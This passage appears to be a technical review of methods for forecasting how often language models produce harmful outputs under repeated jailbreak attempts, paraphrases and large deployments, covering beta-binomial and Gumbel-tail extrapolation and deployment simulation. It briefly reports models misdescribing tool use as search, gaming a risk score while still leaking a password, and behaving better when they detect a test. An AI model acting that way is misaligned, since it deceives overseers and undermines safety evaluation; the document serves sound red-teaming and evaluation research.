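P(h) = C(n, h) × Beta(h + a, n − h + b) / Beta(a, b)

Beta(u, v) means Γ(u)Γ(v)/Γ(u + v). The software finds the a and b that make the observed counts most probable. Fitting the counts directly avoids treating each h/n as the query's exact probability, which would set p to zero for every query without a hit.

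The last step extends the result from n attempts to a larger number N. If a share M(n) of queries has no hit after n attempts, the prediction is:

M(N) ≈ M(n) × (n/N)ᵃ

For example, if a = 0.37 and 25% of queries have not drawn the undesired behaviour after 100 attempts, the predicted share after 1,000 attempts is 0.25 × 0.1⁰·³⁷, or about 10.7%.

Feng and colleagues tested the method on 159 HarmBench requests and two models, GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 8B. They used three attack methods, which automatically altered or rewrote each request, and two judges, making 12 combinations of model, attack and judge. They ran each request 10,000 times to establish the true rates, then drew 100 of those attempts per request and predicted the share of requests with at least one success in 1,000 attempts.

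The predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average. (The introduction gives 1.25, but the table of results supports 1.66.) The baseline, which used h/n as p in 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, was off by 12.04 points. It was easy to beat because it predicts that a request with no hits in 100 attempts will never have one.

In half of the combinations, the true success rate was above 97%, which also made small errors easy to achieve. The largest error was 6 points, with a prediction of 82.5% and a true rate of 88.6%. Nine of the 12 predictions were too low and two were too high. Feng and colleagues list this tendency to underestimate, which is the more dangerous error in a safety test, among the method's limitations.

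With 159 requests and 100 attempts per request, the average error was 1.7 points. It rose to 2.3 with 50 attempts per request and fell to 1.3 with 200. Cutting the number of requests to 40, still with 100 attempts each, raised the average error to 2.9.

The fitted exponents also help explain why ranking attacks by their success on a single attempt can give the wrong order. Against GPT-4.1 mini, with one of the judges, one attack had a fitted average success rate of about 27% per attempt and an exponent a of 0.16, while another had about 15% and 0.37. The second overtook the first at 15 attempts, and after 1,000 it had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the first.

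The share of requests without a hit therefore falls faster with repeated attempts when a is larger. Halving that share takes twice as many attempts when a = 1 and 32 times as many when a = 0.2. One sentence in the paper states the reverse relationship, but the formulas are correct.

One attempt per query is enough to estimate the average elicitation probability, but not how much the probability varies between queries. In a simulation with 10,000 attempts, Feng and colleagues got their most precise estimate of *a* by making about ten attempts at each of 1,000 queries.

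### If the beta shape is wrong near zero

The prediction depends most on the queries with no hits, which are the ones the tester knows least about. The next table shows three sets of queries in which almost the same share have no hits after 100 attempts. In the second and third sets, all the queries not mentioned have high elicitation probabilities.

| Queries near zero | No hit after 100 attempts | After 1,000 | After 10,000 | After a million |
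|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta shape with a = 0.4 | 30% | 12% | 5% | 0.8% |
| 40% of queries at p = 0.003 | 30% | 2% | practically 0% | practically 0% |
| 30% of queries at p = 10⁻⁷ | 30% | 30% | 30% | 27% |

A tester who assumed the first shape would predict 12% after 1,000 attempts, but the true figure could be 2% or 30%. The tester may be able to tell from the other counts that this assumption is wrong. In the third set, for example, many queries would have no hits and hardly any would have one or two. But the tester couldn't tell from the counts whether the queries without hits had p = 10⁻⁵ or p = 10⁻⁷.

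Feng and colleagues checked whether a beta distribution fit their data. The fit passed in nine of the 12 combinations, was marginal in one and failed in two. They attribute the poor fits to borderline results or to too many requests with success rates near 0 or 1. Predictions for those combinations were still reasonably good, but they extrapolated only from 100 attempts to 1,000. A forecast for a million attempts would depend on a part of the distribution that nobody had tested.

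*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) also simulates cases where the true probabilities follow a scaled Kumaraswamy distribution instead of the assumed beta distribution. Both follow a power law near zero, so these simulations don't cover the kind of error in the table.

Feng and colleagues offer an extension for requests that can never succeed, perhaps because a filter always blocks them. It gives a share π of requests a probability of exactly zero, so the success rate levels off at 1 − π. Levi's model has a similar ceiling. π is hard to estimate because a request that can never succeed cannot be distinguished from one with p = 10⁻⁷ in any test of practical size.

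### Twenty-five ways of asking the same thing

These calculations use one fixed wording for each query, but users with the same aim word their requests differently. To see how much this matters, Angell and colleagues asked another model, Grok 3, for 25 paraphrases of each StrongREJECT query. Grok 3 refused to paraphrase four of the 313 queries, which left 309 queries and 7,725 paraphrases. The researchers did not ask for wordings that would get past a refusal.

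They used importance sampling to estimate the probability of a harmful answer to each rewrite. For many rewrites, this probability differed from that of the original query by several orders of magnitude. The table gives their results for two queries, one about making someone feel inferior because of their gender and one about spreading xenophobic attitudes.

| Query | Model | Original wording | Worst of 25 rewrites |
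|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling inferior | Phi-4 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹² | 1.5 × 10⁻³ |
| Feeling inferior | Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.4 × 10⁻³ |
| Feeling inferior | Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 | 0.14 |
| Xenophobic attitudes | Phi-4 | 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.19 |
| Xenophobic attitudes | Llama 3.1 8B | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.28 |
| Xenophobic attitudes | Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.45 |

The lowest estimates may be far too low, so the exact ratios are unreliable. But even if the estimate for the original query were 10,000 times too low, the worst rewrite would still be 30,000 times as likely to draw a harmful answer.

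Choosing the highest of 25 estimates also favours those that are too high by chance. Angell and colleagues therefore took 100 queries and drew 100 ordinary outputs for the original and for the worst rewrite of each. The share of queries with at least one harmful output rose from 11% for the originals to 61% for the rewrites with Llama, from 5% to 31% with Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% with Qwen. Chance errors in the first estimates can't explain these increases, although a wording that regularly causes the judge to mislabel harmless outputs would look harmful both times.

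The comparison doesn't show that the original wordings are unusually safe. Even if the original were a random choice from the 26 wordings, it would be the worst of them only one time in 26. Testing whether paraphrasing raises the risk in general would require comparing the original with the average rewrite.

Some of the rewrites also changed the request. At least three of the ten examples that Angell and colleagues print are milder than the originals, although they describe the rewrites as generally equivalent in meaning. One original asks how to beat up a neighbour without getting caught, while its rewrite asks how to confront the neighbour physically and avoid detection. A model that answers the rewrite more readily may be responding to a difference in what the user wants.

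### Measuring a query or a family of wordings

One query's elicitation probability is therefore a poor guide to how likely other queries on the same topic are to draw the behaviour. If the probability is high, at least one wording can draw the behaviour, but when it is low, other wordings may still draw it often.

Suppose Phi-4's worst rewrite of the xenophobia query has a true probability of 0.19 of drawing a harmful answer, and the other 24 rewrites never draw one.

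| What the user does in 100 attempts | Chance of at least one harmful answer |
|---|---|
| Repeats the original wording | 0.009% |
| Picks one rewrite at random and repeats it | 4% |
| Picks a rewrite at random each time | 53% |

The last two users have the same average probability per attempt, 0.0076. The second user usually repeats a wording that never works, while the third will probably make several attempts with the one that works. Repeating a single query therefore can't simulate a persistent user who rephrases after each refusal.

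Measuring a single query makes sense when its text is fixed, for example when an application sends the same template thousands of times a day or a known jailbreak circulates word for word. A fixed query is also useful for comparing two versions of a model, as long as nobody treats the result as a measure of the whole topic.

When people write their own requests, it is better to measure many wordings of a request than just one. The tester has to specify where the wordings come from, because paraphrases by Grok 3 may not resemble what users write. The tester also has to check that the wordings still ask for the same thing. Using a new wording for every output is enough to estimate the average risk, but the tester needs repeated outputs from each wording to find out whether a few wordings cause most of the failures.

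The tester should report the average, the spread, and the worst result, along with the number of wordings tried, since the highest probability among 250 wordings will usually exceed the highest among 25. If a developer then trains the model to refuse the worst wording, the tester needs new wordings for the next test, because the training may have fixed the model's response to that wording but not to similar ones.

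## Forecasting failures among many more queries

Users will send far more queries than a tester can measure. Jones and colleagues developed a method that uses the elicitation probabilities of a small set of queries to forecast the risk among a much larger number of future queries, even if none of the tested queries has produced a failure.

### Three measures of deployment risk

Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n queries:

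max(p(x₁), …, p(xₙ))

Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold τ. With 𝒟 as the distribution that the queries come from, it is:

P(p(x) > τ), x ~ 𝒟

Aggregate risk is the probability of at least one failure when the model answers each of n queries once:

1 − (1 − p(x₁)) × … × (1 − p(xₙ))

Suppose that one query in a set of 1,000 has an elicitation probability of 0.3, nine have 0.01, and the other 990 have 10⁻⁵. The worst-query risk is 0.3, the behaviour frequency at τ = 0.1 is 0.1%, and the aggregate risk is about 37%. If the developer fixes the riskiest query, the worst-query risk falls to 0.01 and the behaviour frequency to zero, but the aggregate risk is still 9.5%.

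Jones and colleagues derive all three measures from one curve. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only 1 in n queries reaches or exceeds, so Q(100) is the threshold for the riskiest 1% of queries and Q(1,000) for the riskiest 0.1%. They use Q(n) as the forecast of worst-query risk among n queries. They forecast behaviour frequency as 1/n, using the n at which Q(n) equals τ. For aggregate risk, they simulate a deployment by drawing n elicitation probabilities at random, using the measured values for ordinary queries and the forecast curve for queries rarer than any in the test.

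### Extending a line through the riskiest queries

A test of 1,000 queries says little directly about Q(100,000), because it probably contains no query that extreme. The Gumbel-tail method estimates such values by extrapolation. It first converts each elicitation probability into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p and has no upper or lower limit, so extending a line on this scale cannot give a probability above 1. A probability of 10⁻⁶ has a score of −2.63, 10⁻⁴ has −2.22 and 0.5 has 0.37.

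Next comes the survival function, S(ψ), which is the share of queries scoring above ψ. The method assumes that among the riskiest queries its logarithm follows a straight line:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

The slope a is negative because fewer queries reach higher scores. The tester takes the ten highest scores and fits a and b by ordinary least squares. According to a reconstruction in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026), the tester assigns the i-th highest of m scores a survival of i/(m + 1). With 1,000 queries, the fitted points run from about the top 1% to the top 0.1%.

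By definition, one query in n scores above the threshold for n queries, written here as Q_ψ(n). Putting S = 1/n into the line gives:

−ln n = a × Q_ψ(n) + b

Q_ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a

Jones and colleagues print ln n − b in the last formula, which is a sign error. Converting the score back to a probability gives Q(n) = exp(−exp(−Q_ψ(n))).

Suppose that the top 1% threshold is 10⁻⁶ and the top 0.1% threshold is 10⁻⁴. For simplicity, this example draws the line through these two points instead of ten. The slope a is −5.68 and b is −19.52. Each tenfold increase in n divides −ln Q(n) by 1.5:

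| Number of queries, n | −ln Q(n) | Q(n) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.82 | 10⁻⁶ | Test |
| 1,000 | 9.21 | 10⁻⁴ | Test |
| 10,000 | 6.14 | 0.002 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 4.09 | 0.017 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 2.73 | 0.065 | Forecast |

The same line also predicts that about one query in 2.6 million has an elicitation probability above 0.1, and that the average probability over all queries is about 1.3 × 10⁻⁶. The aggregate risk is therefore about 12% for 100,000 queries and 74% for a million, even though the riskiest of the million queries would fail only about one time in 15.

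Small changes in the top scores change the forecast a great deal. If the top 0.1% threshold had been 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻⁴, the forecast for 100,000 queries would have been 0.0003, about 50 times lower.

### Why the tail might be straight

The method takes its name from the Gumbel distribution, which comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many random values follows one of three types of distribution, and the Gumbel is one of them. With location μ and scale β, the probability that a Gumbel value is above ψ is:

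S(ψ) = 1 − exp(−exp(−(ψ − μ)/β))

For large ψ, the inner exponential is tiny, and 1 − e^(−z) is close to z when z is tiny. So S(ψ) is close to exp(−(ψ − μ)/β). The logarithm of that approximation is −ψ/β + μ/β, which is linear in ψ.

The reason for expecting this type rather than the other two is an analogy with training. When developers train a model with more computation, its average error, measured as a negative log probability, tends to fall as a power law. Jones and colleagues suggest that searching through more queries resembles training for longer, so −ln p for the best query found might fall in the same way. The analogy motivates the method but doesn't prove that it works for any particular set of queries.

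The theory also doesn't guarantee a straight line over several orders of magnitude. The maximum of many normally distributed scores tends towards a Gumbel distribution too, but their log survival keeps curving downwards. If the scores in the worked example were normal and had the same top 1% and top 0.1% thresholds, Q(100,000) would be about 0.007, and the straight line's forecast of 0.017 would be more than twice the true value.

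### Tests on Claude models

Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts on their 19 hazardous topics, with about 100,000 queries per topic written by a helpful-only variant of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The target models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base versions, which lack the later training as an assistant. For each topic, the researchers split the queries into an evaluation set of 100 to 1,000 and a "deployment" set of 10,000 to 90,000. They used the evaluation set to forecast the deployment set's worst-query risk, then compared the forecast with the actual maximum.

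Their baseline also used ψ but assumed that all the scores followed a normal distribution. They call it the log-normal method because this assumption makes −ln p log-normal. The method used the mean and standard deviation of the whole evaluation set, so ordinary queries largely determined its forecast for extreme ones.

The next table gives average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast was ten times too high or too low. The first and third rows use the probability of one exact sentence, and the second uses the key-word probability.

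| Forecast | Gumbel-tail error | Log-normal error |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, hazardous topics | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency, hazardous topics | 0.80 | 3.66 |
| Aggregate risk, hazardous topics | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Worst-query risk, misaligned choices | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Behaviour frequency, misaligned choices | 1.05 | 4.10 |

For worst-query risk on hazardous topics, 72% of the Gumbel-tail forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.4 powers of ten on average, or a factor of about 2,500. The paper also reports that 86% of forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten, but its detailed results don't include an evaluation set of 900.

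Averaged over the deployment sizes, the Gumbel-tail error fell from 2.0 with 100 evaluation queries to 1.3 with 1,000, while the log-normal error hardly changed. For deployment sets of 50,000 or more, there were only enough queries for one split per topic, so those results depend more on chance.

The Gumbel-tail method underestimated worst-query risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. Even a tester who knew Q(n) exactly would underestimate the maximum about 63% of the time, because the chance that at least one of n random queries exceeds Q(n) is 1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ. Jones and colleagues write that an unbiased method should underestimate half the time, but 63% is the right comparison for their forecast. The 34% rate therefore suggests a stronger upward bias than a comparison with 50% would.

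For behaviour frequency, the researchers drew 1,000 random evaluation sets per topic and used thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9. They made a forecast only when the true frequency was so low that the evaluation set was unlikely to contain a query above the threshold. The baseline did much worse here because a modest error in a high quantile becomes a very large error in the number of queries above a threshold. Averaging the Gumbel-tail forecasts over all the random evaluation sets halved the error to 0.38, but a tester with only one evaluation set can't do this.

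The aggregate-risk test simulated deployments of up to 500,000 uses, and the error grew only slightly, from 1.1 at 10,000 uses to 1.4 at 500,000. But the simulation drew repeatedly from the same 100,000 or so queries, so the larger deployments contained no rarer queries than the original set. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that this resampling slightly understates the true risk.

### Forecasts from sampled outputs

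Most of these results concern a single sentence or word. In the smaller experiment with sampled outputs from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers screened the topics with 100 queries from each of two query-writing instructions and kept only cases where every query drew the key word in fewer than half of its outputs. They then used sets of 100–1,000 queries to forecast results for sets of 1,000–10,000.

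The paper's main text gives an average absolute log error of 0.172, or a factor of about 1.5, but its appendix gives 0.12. Using the highest probability in the evaluation set as the forecast had a log error of 0.47. When the maximum was below 0.5 in the evaluation set but above 0.5 in the deployment set, the method predicted the crossing 75% of the time. The paper doesn't give a false-alarm rate.

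The factor of 1.5 is not directly comparable with the factor of 50 in the sentence test. With 100 outputs per query, the smallest estimate above zero is 1%, so two nonzero estimates can't differ by more than a factor of 100. Sentence probabilities can differ by many more orders of magnitude.

Sampling noise also affects the "true" maximum. If 10,000 queries all had an elicitation probability of 1% and the tester drew 100 outputs from each, the highest count would usually be six or seven, so the estimated worst-query risk would be 6% or 7% instead of 1%. A forecast can match this noisy maximum and still be wrong about the underlying probability.

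### Misaligned choices and red-team budgets

The same method forecast how likely a system prompt was to make Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose a misaligned option in a two-option question. Across all questions, its average absolute error was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. The errors were closer, at 0.14 and 0.18, when no system prompt in the evaluation set had pushed the probability above 0.5, which is when a developer would most want a forecast.

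The two methods performed about equally on a measure that combined ten questions, with absolute errors of 0.07 for Gumbel-tail and 0.06 for the baseline. So the Gumbel-tail method has no clear advantage in predicting a tendency that shows up across several questions.

Jones and colleagues also used forecasts to plan red-teaming. A tester with a fixed budget could buy many queries written by Claude 3.5 Haiku or fewer written by the more expensive Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If Sonnet queries cost ten times as much, for example, the choice might be between 50,000 Haiku queries and 5,000 Sonnet queries. The tester would take a small sample from each model, extend both lines, and choose the model with the higher forecast maximum.

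Across 223 combinations of budget, price and sample size, the forecasts picked the better model 63% of the time. Always choosing the model that was better more often would have been right 54% of the time. The forecasts' accuracy rose to 79% when the two maxima differed by more than a factor of 100. The paper doesn't report how accurate the simple rule was in those cases, so it's hard to tell how much of the 79% is due to the forecasts. The plain-language account by Jones and colleagues gives the 79% but no other accuracy figure.

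### Forecasting unseen paraphrases

Angell and colleagues made a forecast without assuming any tail shape. They used their importance-sampling estimates for the 7,725 paraphrases, assigning 30% at random to an evaluation set and 70% to a deployment set. Let F(τ) be the share of evaluation queries with an elicitation probability of at most τ. If new queries come independently from the same distribution, the chance that at least one of n exceeds τ is:

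1 − F(τ)ⁿ

For example, if 2% of the evaluation queries exceed τ, the chance that at least one of 50 new queries will too is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Angell and colleagues plot the predicted and actual risks for several thresholds and describe the match as reliable.

The random split made this an easy test. Each of the 309 original questions had 25 paraphrases, and the chance that all 25 ended up in the deployment set was 0.7²⁵, or about one in 7,500. So every question in the deployment set almost certainly had paraphrases in the evaluation set too. The test shows that some wordings of a question can help predict the risk from its other wordings. Testing whether the forecast works for new questions would require keeping all the paraphrases of a question in the same set.

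The formula also can't predict anything worse than the evaluation set contains. If no evaluation query exceeds τ, then F(τ) = 1 and the forecast risk is zero for any number of future queries. This matters little when the deployment set is only 2.3 times as large as the evaluation set, but a developer planning for a million times as many queries would need some assumption about the tail. Angell and colleagues suggest using their estimates in the Gumbel-tail method in place of sentence probabilities.

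### Ten points and a curved tail

In May 2026, Schwarzer and Niekum tested the Gumbel-tail method on eleven open models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters. Their queries were real user messages marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The undesired behaviour was to start the reply with an offensive word, so they could compute its probability in one forward pass. They fitted the line to 44 messages, forecast the highest probability in deployment sets of various sizes, and repeated each test 200 times.

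For every model, the forecasts were too low at some deployment sizes. At each model's worst deployment size, the median forecast was too low by a factor of 5 to 246. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast. In the Gemma 3 family, the factor was 55 for the smallest model, 5 for the next and 246 for the largest.

These results look much worse than those for Claude, but the evaluation sets were smaller. The ten highest of 44 scores are nearly the top quarter, so the line describes fairly ordinary messages as well as extreme ones. In a separate analysis with 5,000 fitted messages and 50,000 deployment messages, Schwarzer and Niekum found that forecasts were too high on average for four of five scores, including text length and toxicity. For the probability that Qwen3 0.6B would begin with an offensive word, the average forecast was too low with 1,000 fitted messages and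 too high with 5,000 or 25,000. A developer therefore can't assume the method never underestimates risk.

Some of the upward bias comes from the fitting procedure. The method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a one-in-1,001 event, but its true rarity varies from sample to sample. Averaged on a logarithmic scale, the top query is about 1.8 times rarer than its assigned position, while the tenth is only about 5% rarer. This difference tilts the fitted line towards higher forecasts. In the worked example, the tilt would typically make the forecast for a tenfold extrapolation about twice the actual maximum, even if the tail were perfectly straight. Changing the assigned positions can remove this bias, but not the random variation from using only ten points.

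Fitting the line to more points reduces random variation but brings in less extreme queries, which may lie on a different part of the curve. A tester can check for this by varying the number of points, or by hiding the riskiest queries and forecasting them from the rest. Neither check covers the part of the tail beyond the evaluation set. The Claude tests extrapolated by a factor of at most 900, whereas a forecast from 1,000 queries to a billion extrapolates by a factor of a million.

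### Rare kinds of query

The evaluation set may also contain no examples of the most dangerous kind of query. Suppose one query in 5,000 uses a trick that draws the undesired behaviour half the time. A test of 1,000 queries has an 82% chance of including none of these. A deployment of 100,000 would include about 20, so the true worst-query risk would be 0.5, even if the line fitted to the other queries gave 0.017.

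Schwarzer and Niekum point out that no forecasting method can predict the risk of rare queries if common ones carry little information about them. They propose training the model to make the forecast accurate. In one experiment, Qwen3 0.6B had to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the queries were attacks optimised to extract it. An evaluation set of 44 queries usually contained none of these attacks, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. Before training, the forecast was typically off by a factor of about 57. Training reduced this to about 1.8 and lowered the highest probability of a leak.

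The training can damage the model. In Schwarzer and Niekum's first runs on the toxic WildChat messages, the forecasts improved, but most of the replies they checked consisted of asterisks. A gentler version of the training left the models able to answer normally and reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 3.2. Schwarzer and Niekum warn that a model may learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer, for example by leaking the password later in the reply. They recommend checking the model with measurements that the training didn't use.

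### When future queries differ

These forecasts all assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the tested ones. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when this assumption fails. Pernice and Aranguri note that the scaling pattern may reflect the mix of queries in a dataset more than the model's outputs in a given situation. If a different AI model had written the test queries, the slope might have been different.

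In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) built queries by turning random numbers into strings of tokens from a second model's vocabulary, then estimated how often the target model would respond with extremely long or repetitive text. The estimates changed substantially when they used a different second model. They describe the results as controlled measures for comparing models, not estimates of how often the behaviour will occur in use.

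Two sets of queries can be almost identical overall and still have very different worst cases. Schwarzer and Niekum prove this with a distribution in which only two queries in n are of a very risky kind. As n grows, the overall difference from the tested distribution shrinks towards zero, but the gap between the extreme scores can be arbitrarily large. In the password experiment, when they fitted the line only to the mildest attacks and forecast the result for stronger ones, the typical error rose from a factor of about 57 to more than 5,000.

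A developer can adjust the forecast if they can put an upper bound on how much more common risky queries might become. For example, if queries above any high score will be at most ten times as common as in the test, the developer can use the forecast for ten times as many queries. In the worked example, this means using the forecast for one million queries instead of 100,000, which raises the forecast worst-query risk from 0.017 to 0.065.

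Such a limit is hard to justify when users adapt. Suppose someone finds the one query in 100,000 with an elicitation probability of 0.017 and posts it online, and copies of it become 1% of the traffic. The next 100,000 queries would include 1,000 copies and produce about 17 failures on average, while the original forecast implied 0.13. Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to measure elicitation probabilities after release and updating the forecast, which would detect such a change once the new queries began to arrive.

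### Forecasts that a developer checked after release

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a related forecast that the company has used when deciding whether to release models. OpenAI takes recent conversations with an older model, removes the last response from each, and has the new model write a replacement. The forecast rate is the share of replacements that show an undesired behaviour. With one output per query, this method estimates the average elicitation probability across traffic, but not the probability for each query.

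In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) fixed predictions for 20 behaviours in GPT-5.4 before looking at the actual rates, although they had changed the procedure after the model's release. They also made retrospective forecasts for earlier models. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5.

The largest error in the GPT-5.4 forecasts was a factor of 21, for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator but presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2. Overall, the GPT-5.4 forecasts were no more accurate than assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. But they had a smaller error than that assumption for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5.

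To find the cause of the errors, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 rewrite responses in its own later traffic. Most of the large errors remained, so they came mainly from differences between the simulation and the real service, such as how tools behaved. With a perfect simulation, the change in users' queries would have caused an error of at most about 2.5-fold. This is encouraging evidence that past traffic can predict average rates after a model upgrade. It is much weaker evidence about the rarest queries, where a few new attacks could matter more than everything else.

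Replaying real conversations also makes it harder for a model to recognise a test. If a model behaves better when a query looks like a test, every measured probability may be too low, and more test queries won't correct the forecast. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real traffic and 5.1% of simulated traffic as an evaluation, but almost 100% of some traditional test sets.

Outside testers without access to a developer's private conversations can still make forecasts by replaying public ones, though less accurately. Forecasts based on 100,000 WildChat conversations were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data.

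OpenAI says its method can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. The behaviour in the worked example has an average probability of about one in 770,000, which is below that limit, but it would probably occur within a million uses. A developer could forecast such rare failures from realistic queries by estimating elicitation probabilities for the replayed queries and extending a line through the highest ones. The forecast would still depend on the shape of the tail and on whether the replayed traffic contained the riskiest kinds of query.
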